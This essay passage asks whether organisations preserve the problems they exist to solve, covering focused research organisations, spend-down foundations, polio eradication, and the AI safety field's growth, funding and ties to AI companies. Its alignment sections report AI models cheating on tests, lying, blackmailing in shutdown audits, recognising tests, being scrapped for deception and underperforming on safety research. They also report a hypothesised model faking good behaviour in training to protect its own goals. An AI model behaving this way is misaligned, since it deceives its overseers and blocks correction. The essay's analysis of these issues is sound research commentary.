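Many early FRO proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical targets into contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that nobody could forecast the right targets years ahead. They now recommend a fixed overall aim, near-term goals that the team revises several times a year, and points at which the team may have to abandon the project. This is sensible for research, but it gives up some of the discipline that economists see in a deadline the funder can't extend.

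Each FRO is supposed to plan from the start whether its tools will go to a permanent foundation, a government or a company. Convergent expects the staff of a successful FRO to find good jobs easily, because they will be the leading experts in the field they helped to create. If so, their continuation value is low, and they lose little by finishing.

However, FROs do not test whether a time limit helps anyone solve a famous problem. Convergent tells applicants that going directly for a field's "white whale" is a common mistake, and it prefers unglamorous tools and datasets that other researchers need. It is also much easier to say when a tool is finished.

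The first two FROs, E11 Bio and Cultivarium, started in 2021, and neither has overrun the seven-year limit. E11 Bio has used a new method to map part of a mouse's hippocampus, and was advertising for a scientist in February 2026 (Convergent Research, *E11 Bio*, 2026). Cultivarium, which makes tools for growing and modifying unusual microbes, won new support from the Wellcome Trust in 2025 to extend its work to fungi and archaea.

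The third example is further from its original plan. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean, a language in which computers check mathematical proofs, self-sustaining. It hoped to become a foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust. In July 2025 the financier Alex Gerko gave it $5 million for a three-year project, according to a Lean FRO presentation. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 adds three AI projects, including a library of mathematics written by AI agents, and contains no plan for closing. Success has brought Lean's developers more work, and a five-year limit looks less natural than it did in 2023. With so many AI-written proofs to check, carrying on may well be right.

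Forest Neurotech, an FRO formed in 2023 to develop ultrasound devices for reading and influencing brain activity, took the company route. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, were named among the founders of Merge Labs, a company with $252 million from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Forest will continue as a non-profit and work with the company, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*. Convergent can fairly count this as a way of getting a technology used, but it also shows that the people an FRO most needs may find something more attractive before its term ends. A deadline doesn't prevent that, and it doesn't stop a parent organisation from ending the work early. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve alignment, and it broke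 up the team within one.

It is too early to say whether FROs finish well. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in autumn 2025 that the first handovers were under way, and Marblestone thinks people should judge the model over about ten years. He also argues that no other kind of organisation could have released the early tools, but this is hard to check without similar attempts by universities or companies for comparison. Governments are already backing the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency helped to launch two FROs in April 2026, according to Convergent Research (2026). *Team Science needs Teamwork*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a version planned by the US National Science Foundation that would cost $10–50 million a year.

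### Foundations that spend everything

Most large foundations live on investment income and can last indefinitely. A few spend their capital by a set date. Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, having given away about $8 billion. In 2025 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend around $200 billion and close by the end of 2045. A foundation with a closing date has no reason to preserve a problem, because it will close whether or not anyone solves the problem.

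When a foundation is designed to close, its grantees usually want to carry on. The Aaron Diamond Foundation in New York spent all its money and closed in 1996, five years after it had helped to open an AIDS research centre. Scientists there contributed to the drug combinations that made HIV treatable. The centre, which had a strong scientific reputation and could apply for government grants, outlived the foundation and later moved to Columbia University.

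Small advocacy groups are in a weaker position. Atlantic had been one of the main private supporters of such groups in Ireland, and few other foundations there could take its place. Even with several years' warning and a large final grant, a group might not find another donor.

Foundations also risk losing their own staff before they close, since the people with the best prospects can leave first. Some pay bonuses to those who stay until an agreed date. Most of what is known about these closures comes from case histories, many of which the foundations paid for.

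### Smallpox and polio

The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967 and hoped to finish in ten years, a target it missed by ten months. The last person to catch the disease naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. An independent commission spent two years looking for hidden cases and certified eradication in December 1979. Countries stopped vaccinating, and the WHO wound the programme down. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still keep the virus, and governments have repeatedly postponed its destruction.

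In 1988 the WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The disease was then paralysing about 350,000 people a year, mostly children. In 2024 the wild virus caused 99 cases, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The organisers have moved the deadline several times, most recently to 2027 for the wild virus and 2029 for the main strain derived from the vaccine.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
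| Signs of infection | Nearly everyone develops a rash | About 1 in 200 people is paralysed |
| Vaccine | One dose, stable in heat | Several doses, kept cold |
| Vaccine's own risk of spreading disease | Very small | Live oral vaccine can regain the power to paralyse |
| Approximate cost of the campaign | $300 million | More than $20 billion so far |

Biology explains most of the difference. Smallpox teams could find each patient by the rash and vaccinate the people nearby, but polio teams can't see most infections. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, the chance that a chain of 200 infections paralyses nobody is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Even after 500 infections it is about 8 per cent. The teams therefore have to vaccinate nearly every child repeatedly, and if one district keeps them out, the virus can spread from there back into neighbouring districts.

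The polio programme made this worse in 2016, when it removed the type 2 strain from the oral vaccine worldwide without first stopping the existing outbreaks. It did so because wild type 2 had disappeared and only the vaccine was still causing type 2 disease. The outbreaks spread among children who no longer had immunity, and paralysed more than 3,000 of them. Politics also hindered vaccination. Leaders in northern Nigeria suspended it in 2003, the Taliban have banned door-to-door campaigns, and the CIA used a sham vaccination drive in Pakistan while looking for Osama bin Laden. Smallpox workers also faced wars, but they could finish an area in fewer visits.

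The polio programme meets some of the conditions for problem preservation. In some years it supplied about a fifth of the WHO's budget, and its staff did much of the vaccination against other diseases in poor countries. Yet it has eradicated two of the three wild strains, and it began planning for the loss of its income years ago. The wild virus has survived mainly where vaccinators have the most trouble reaching children, which suggests that polio persists because the work is difficult rather than because the programme benefits from continuing.

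The polio programme's typical failure is to set deadlines that are too optimistic. Donors have heard since the 1990s that a few more years of money would finish the job, so they can now infer little from a new date. The organisers may have had no attractive alternative. American fusion researchers had lost support in Congress by giving honest forecasts, and a polio campaign that asked for forty years in 1988 might never have started.

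## AI safety forms a field around alignment

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to build superhuman AI. Within a few years he decided that such a system could destroy humanity unless somebody first worked out how to control its aims, and the institute turned to alignment. The other main organization working on the problem was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Both were small, and few universities or companies took the subject seriously.

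Large-scale philanthropic funding began in the mid-2010s, mainly from Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. The AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI set up safety teams, and former OpenAI staff founded a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. Training programmes for such jobs followed. MATS, which began in 2021, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. It reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety.

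By September 2025 the field had about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In 2022 McAleese had estimated 300 and 100. These are some of the larger technical employers in the 2025 count:

| Organisation | Kind | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | 50 |
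| Anthropic | AI company | 40 |
| METR | Evaluator | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | 30 |
| Apart Research | Non-profit | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 |
| MATS | Training programme | 20 |
| OpenAI | AI company | 15 |

McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made an intuitive guess for each organisation. The company figures are probably too low, because they leave out people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

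Many people who publish on AI safety work outside these organisations. Safety papers made up 0.3 per cent of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Fewer than one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most of their authors could presumably move to another topic if somebody solved alignment, so they have less to lose than MIRI would have had.

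### Searching where the light is

The best-known complaint about the field's incentives is *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each with a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob has some modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, it selects for tractable work, because anyone can see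 that researchers like Bob are producing something, even though it is hard to measure whether their work makes human survival more likely.

He thinks people also have a mental reaction to hard problems, which he calls "flinching away". Carol, another invented newcomer, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People would then never see the fault, so they couldn't learn from it or train it away. She wonders for a few seconds whether one could do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to an easier problem. Afterwards, she may tell herself that her work will help with the next generation of AI, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

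In Wentworth's account, company sponsorship strengthens the effect. A chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, barely disguised versions of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but Paul's can be loosely interpreted to allow it, so Sam adopts Paul's. The version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The company's money now supports that version, although neither thinker has changed his mind.

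Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, instead of ordinary science students from university clubs, and to give them a community of their own. He says that physicists tend to see immediately how to approach the hard problems, though an approach is still far from a solution. His evidence is mostly his impression of people he has met, including those at the ILIAD conference.

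The larger weakness is that he assumes most alignment research is beside the point and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also concedes that his account of selection would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones. So the essay explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that alignment research has.

McAleese's count offers a little support. About 120 people worked at organisations focused mainly on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and 100 at those focused on evaluations. Eight worked at organisations focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems that used to be MIRI's speciality. But the field would also have these proportions if most researchers had looked at agent foundations and sensibly judged it unpromising.

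### The case for working on present models

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett made the argument again in *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026), writing that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The exceptions they listed were Christiano's Alignment Research Center, a new organisation now called Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. They weren't accusing anyone, since neither of them works on alignment either, and they later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

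One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. The commenter thought that methods for supervising models, making them honest and predicting how training carries over to new situations will probably still matter as models improve. In this view, it may be enough to align a system slightly better than people and let it help align the next, rather than align a vastly superior one in one go. The commenter compared this to "building the plane as we fly it", but also thought that the field underrates theory and saw a real chance that present methods will break down if AI improves very fast.

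Others argued from history. One commenter wrote that most branches of science and engineering grew by trial and error with a narrow understanding, and that the theory came later. Someone offered general relativity as a counterexample, and the discussion moved on to early nuclear reactors. Before any reactor ran, physicists knew that a chain reaction would grow once each neutron produced more than one successor. They still had to measure how many successors each neutron produced, because they couldn't calculate it from first principles. The reactor example supports combining theory and experiment, which neither side opposes.

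They disagree about whether the last AI system that people can safely test will be enough like the first one they can't. People can learn by trial and error if they survive their mistakes. A commenter also pointed out that people trying to align today's models will be drawn to methods that work because the models are weak. If so, years of real progress could suddenly stop being useful.

Since Wentworth wrote, the neglected side has begun to receive funding. Resolution started in June 2026 with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of mathematics to machine learning. It has a grant of up to $160 million and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders say that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", but they have an interest in saying so because they compete with those companies for staff.

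One of Resolution's bets is debate, which its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent. In Wentworth's example of easy work, debate is the approach Bob takes. The field disagrees about which problems are the hard ones, so it is difficult to say who is working on easier problems instead.

### What the companies study

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

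| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| AI systems that are safe by design | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 3% |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave, for study) | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% |
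| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0% |

The top topic is also the most commercially useful, because training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less offensive. Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in companies' incentives to study model organisms, interactions between systems or safety by design. But by late 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, was listing model organisms and control among the field's most important work. The study deliberately left out what employees care about, which may explain the difference. It also covers only published papers, and companies don't publish all their safety work.

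Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made nearly the opposite complaint to Wentworth's. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while work on bias had declined. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publicise harm from its own product. But the universities' figure was only 6 per cent, so those incentives can't be the main reason for the gap. Researchers outside the companies also lack data on how people use the models, which would discourage even those who wanted to study these matters.

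### Three endings

Organisations that stop working on alignment are a better test of problem preservation than those that carry on. Three prominent ones stopped in 2024.

MIRI announced in January that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. McAleese gives 2024 as the end of its technical work. MIRI told its donors that the research they had paid for wouldn't be ready, whereas an institute trying to live off the problem would have been wiser to report steady progress and ask for another grant. But MIRI survived, and a sceptic can say that it found a goal with better prospects. If its goal was always to prevent an AI catastrophe, only the means changed, as Perrow might have said of the polio foundation. Its new work still depends on alignment being unsolved, because a solution would remove much of the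 case for stopping AI development.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April. By its own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Nobody had solved the problems it studied, and other organisations in the field were growing quickly. The institute may well have wanted to continue, but as with the government agencies that Lewis counted, the decision belonged to people with other concerns.

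OpenAI's Superalignment team was the closest thing the field has had to an organisation designed to finish its work. The company launched the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and set a four-year deadline. Leike explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24* (2023), that the team would first build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic and continued with much the same plan.

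None of the four explanations for an open problem fits this ending well. Ten months is too short to show that alignment is hard, and OpenAI earned nothing from keeping it unsolved. The company made its money selling AI, so work on alignment competed with its main business. Alignment can go unsolved because a powerful institution doesn't depend on it enough. The episode also shows that a deadline has limited force when it binds only the researchers and not the company that employs them.

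### Why nobody can declare alignment solved

Alignment has no agreed success criterion partly because researchers mean different things by the word. In the comments on Nguyen and Barnett's post, some people wanted methods that would work for an AI of any ability, while others would settle for aligning the first superintelligent systems if those could align their successors. It is also unclear whether an aligned AI must share human values or only follow instructions. One commenter thought that the Alignment Research Center would accept a model with terrible aims if it reliably never acted on them.

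Alignment would be hard to measure even with an agreed definition. Anthropic's best overall measure is automated auditing, which Leike (2026) describes in *Alignment is not solved*. One AI puts the model in an awkward situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025.

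A good test result proves much less than a bad one, which shows that something is wrong. A model that passes 10,000 independent tests could still fail 3 times in every 10,000, because a model with that failure rate would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, which a model may be able to recognise. Anthropic removed training data that had made its Opus 4.5 model much more aware of being tested. The model then also misbehaved less, and Leike's best guess is that such awareness accounts for little of the overall improvement.

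Another measure shows where the difficulty lies. To imitate people supervising a superior AI, researchers train a strong model on answers from a weak one and calculate the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the three scores are 70, 60 and 80 per cent, the result is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or one half. A method that scored close to 1 would be very encouraging. But calculating the denominator requires the correct answers, which nobody has for tasks beyond human ability. CASP's organisers could wait for a laboratory to determine a protein's shape, but no laboratory can yet determine whether a superhuman system has good intentions.

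### How close is it?

Several prominent researchers became more optimistic around the start of 2026. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Both thought current models had turned out better than they had feared. Models trained on human writing already understand a good deal about human values, and Garriga-Alonso adds that gradual progress lets researchers learn from their mistakes.

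Leike wrote in January that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous in early 2025, because models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on tests and lying, but simple remedies then worked. Anthropic added some training examples aimed at behaviour such as blackmail, and in its tests the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero. Leike still calls this alignment "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what today's models do.

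His colleague Hubinger gives more weight to future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he considers whether alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme or settling P versus NP, a major open question in computer science. He finds present models fairly well aligned, but thinks that nothing so far rules out alignment being as hard as Apollo. He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, because that would reward acquiring resources and influence. A model that developed its own long-term goals might then behave well in training to protect those goals, and training that judged only its behaviour would no longer correct it.

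At the start of 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25 per cent, and he still considers it the most worrying. But he has lowered his estimate for another danger, that models become misaligned just from learning to predict text, from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. Someone who wanted the problem to remain unsolved would have little reason to announce that part of it now seemed less likely.

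The mood was darker by the autumn. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped a model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive. The view in the title is that of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had said the previous December that safe AI was possible, but only with regulation. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. He puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

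Irving takes a middle position. He told Reed in June that the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. At a conference in August, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond existing human institutions. Irving held up his hand to signal strong disagreement, as gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript*.

These opinions don't closely follow employers' interests. An AI company benefits if alignment looks nearly solved, because it can sell its models with less objection, while an independent safety organisation needs donors to believe there is work left. Yet Leike and Hubinger work for the same company and differ in emphasis. Christiano runs a non-profit and sits on OpenAI's board, so he has reasons to favour either view.

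A less visible bias comes from people leaving the field. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers think alignment is nearly solved, and 20 of those 30 quit, as Garriga-Alonso did. The share who hold that view falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent (10 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. This resembles Econlib's story of the activist group that admits success and shrinks. A poll of alignment researchers will therefore tend to overstate how unsolved the problem looks, by an unknown amount.

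### Handing the work to AI

Alignment researchers are trying to build machines that can solve alignment, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to preserve the problem for their own sake. According to Leike, by January 2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, reading most of the transcripts and carrying out audits. It had also passed the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Resolution also plans to spend heavily on automation, and describes the work as mostly mundane, such as having one company's model check the output of another's.

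Leike argues that with this route, people only need to build a system that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They should be able to check the system's work because it is in their own field.

A commenter on Leike's post doubted that last step. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Every piece of code and every choice of what to plot also involves judgement, so nobody can isolate that judgement and check it. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks without clear right answers, but thinks that repeated experiments and human taste can make up for much of this. The models also may not do their best. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research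 tasks.

Alignment researchers' rush to automate their own work is still only moderate evidence of good faith. Most of them expect AI to take over that work soon whatever they do, so they give up little by helping. Those who direct the AI systems may end up with larger budgets, and Resolution says that most of its impact would come from successful automation, "which means lots of tokens". Companies also want automated researchers for reasons unrelated to safety.

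Automation can also be a reason to put off the hard problems. Carol's excuse, that better AI will deal with them later, is now close to the official plan of several organisations, and Christiano describes it as the current hope. Hubinger supports the plan but insists that people must work on the hard problems in the meantime. Researchers who have never tried them won't know what to ask the AI for or whether its answer is good, and in a race between companies there may not be time to learn.

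## Money and the opposing charges against AI safety

AI safety gets much of its money from AI companies and from a few donors who made fortunes in technology. Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some say safety non-profits depend on alarm for their income, because donors pay them to worry. Others say the field is too close to the companies and will end up calling the problem manageable. Still others suspect the companies of talking about danger to sell their products or shape regulation.

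### Who pays

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding, which would make the total roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. The article is not always reliable, since it later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011, which is too low by a factor of more than twenty.

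The other large donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019 with backing from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy has put $198 million towards reducing risks from AI. Much of this money goes to the same organisations that Coefficient supports. Even the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety is a partnership with Coefficient. The field lost another donor, and about $32 million a year in safety grants, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

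Coefficient itself has said that the field needs more funders. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, described the situation as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had a grievance, because Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, but a small organisation like his has few other places to ask for money.

Company spending is harder to estimate. McAleese counted 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025. Assuming a plausible $1 million a year per person in pay and overheads, the three companies spend a total of $85 million a year. That is more than twice Coefficient's average of under $40 million, and it excludes computing power and people who work on safety only part of the time. The companies therefore probably outspend the largest donor.

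### What the Anthropic listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised to give away a large part of it. The table values their promises at the listing price:

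| Source of gifts | Approximate value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Most holders must wait up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $46 billion | Three for one for longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |
| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding, with shares locked up for as long as a year |

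Without the founders' pledges, the total is about $136 billion, and each $1 change in the share price changes it by about $1.6 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. The promised gifts lost about $39 billion in value in three trading sessions, more than a hundred times the $336 million that Coefficient is believed to have spent on AI safety since 2017.

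Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. The charities that Pollard interviewed work on poverty and wild animals, and they are careful not to count on the money. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let them recommend gifts later and have no minimum annual payout. But if only 1 per cent of the $136 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion, about four times Coefficient's $336 million.

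Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

### How a donor's shares affect its grants

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, holds $4 billion of it in shares of one AI company, and gives away 5 per cent of its assets each year, or $500 million. If the shares triple in value, its annual giving rises to $900 million. If they halve, perhaps because a government has stopped the company from training new models, it falls to $400 million. Safety groups that depend on the foundation would have more money when the company they worry about was doing well, and less if their own warnings helped restrain it. Stan describes outside scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI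 valuations".

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit, which they have not named, so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. This removes one motive, but if the non-profit has kept the shares, how much it can give away still depends on their price.

A safety group that hopes for some of the $136 billion probably has far more reason to worry about the donors' goodwill than about the share price. A group hoping for a thousandth of the total, or $136 million, would lose about $1.4 million if it published a damaging report that took 1 per cent off the share price, but it would lose the full $136 million if the report offended the donors so much that they dropped the group. Some donors may prefer candid grantees, though, and Anthropic's employees don't all agree with one another.

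One example of these ties is SaferAI, which rates twelve AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its methods. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has also lowered its score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to explain as a favour to an investor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* considers the ratings rigorous but objects to the arrangement because SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. A drug company in the same position would have to disclose the connection.

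### The charge that non-profits live off alarm

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, according to Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its most advanced forms. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. By her count, these donors had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing the risk that AI could end humanity.

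By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt was putting the total at nearly $3 billion. The earlier figure was close to the $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion implied by *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The total may have almost tripled within a year because donors gave much more, or because the count grew to cover more groups, years or kinds of spending. In May 2026 Coefficient expected to make about $1 billion in grants that year, though it supports many causes besides AI.

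Whichever figure is right, the total combines very different kinds of spending. It counts a university laboratory that studies how models work alongside a group that lobbies for a ban, although only the second is trying to change public opinion. The total therefore shows how much donors care about the risk, but not how much they have spent on raising alarm. A count of philanthropic gifts also leaves out the companies' own safety teams and the other side's spending. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that $175 million in political spending helped to defeat state laws on AI.

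Sacks pointed to polls in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways, and a poll about benefits and harms in general is weak evidence about fear of extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about.

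Adelstein's answer was better in 2025 than it is now. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that in a *Politico* poll the following September, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Fear of extinction had become common, and advocacy groups had been trying to spread it for years. But the heads of the leading companies had also issued warnings that month, so we can't tell from the poll who persuaded people.

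Advocates of AI safety certainly planned some of their campaign. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a student newspaper's investigation, describes a premeditated effort by political committees, charities and research groups to win support for a government slowdown. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports safety money entering American elections, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates safeguards. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, but argues that industry insiders and political groups were behind much of the campaign to discredit them. Vaccination campaigners also coordinate and take donations, which does not determine whether their claims are true.

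Some safety groups may well exaggerate the danger, as the polio foundation did, but exaggerating it doesn't keep alignment unsolved. Donors like Moskovitz also fund technical research on alignment, which a donor who wanted to preserve the problem would have little reason to do.

### The charge that the field is too close to the companies

On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

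The personal ties are easy to document. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has been involved with effective altruism since 2008, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). Both siblings have since distanced themselves from the label, though Shultz finds this unconvincing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but it also found no mechanism to prevent this.

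Such ties can matter without anyone giving an order. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a March 2026 essay that describes the process as a cycle. Effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, the companies become valuable, and their employees' wealth flows back to the organisations that judge those companies. Groups whose work is compatible with the companies' survival get funded, while groups that conclude the companies should stop are at a disadvantage. Wentworth described the same kind of selection for research topics. Here it acts on opinions about the companies, and it would work even if every researcher were completely honest.

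One weakness of the charge is that many of the people it covers have criticised Anthropic openly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that several prominent safety figures broke with the company before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

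These critics mostly work elsewhere, so the charge may still hold for people whose income depends on the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its mission, can delay or stop a model's release on safety grounds. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that one former employee doubted the trust had "any meaningful power" and that outside experts expected financial motives to influence it. The trust will face its first real test when it has to choose between a safety concern and a profitable release.

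### The charge that companies profit from talk of danger

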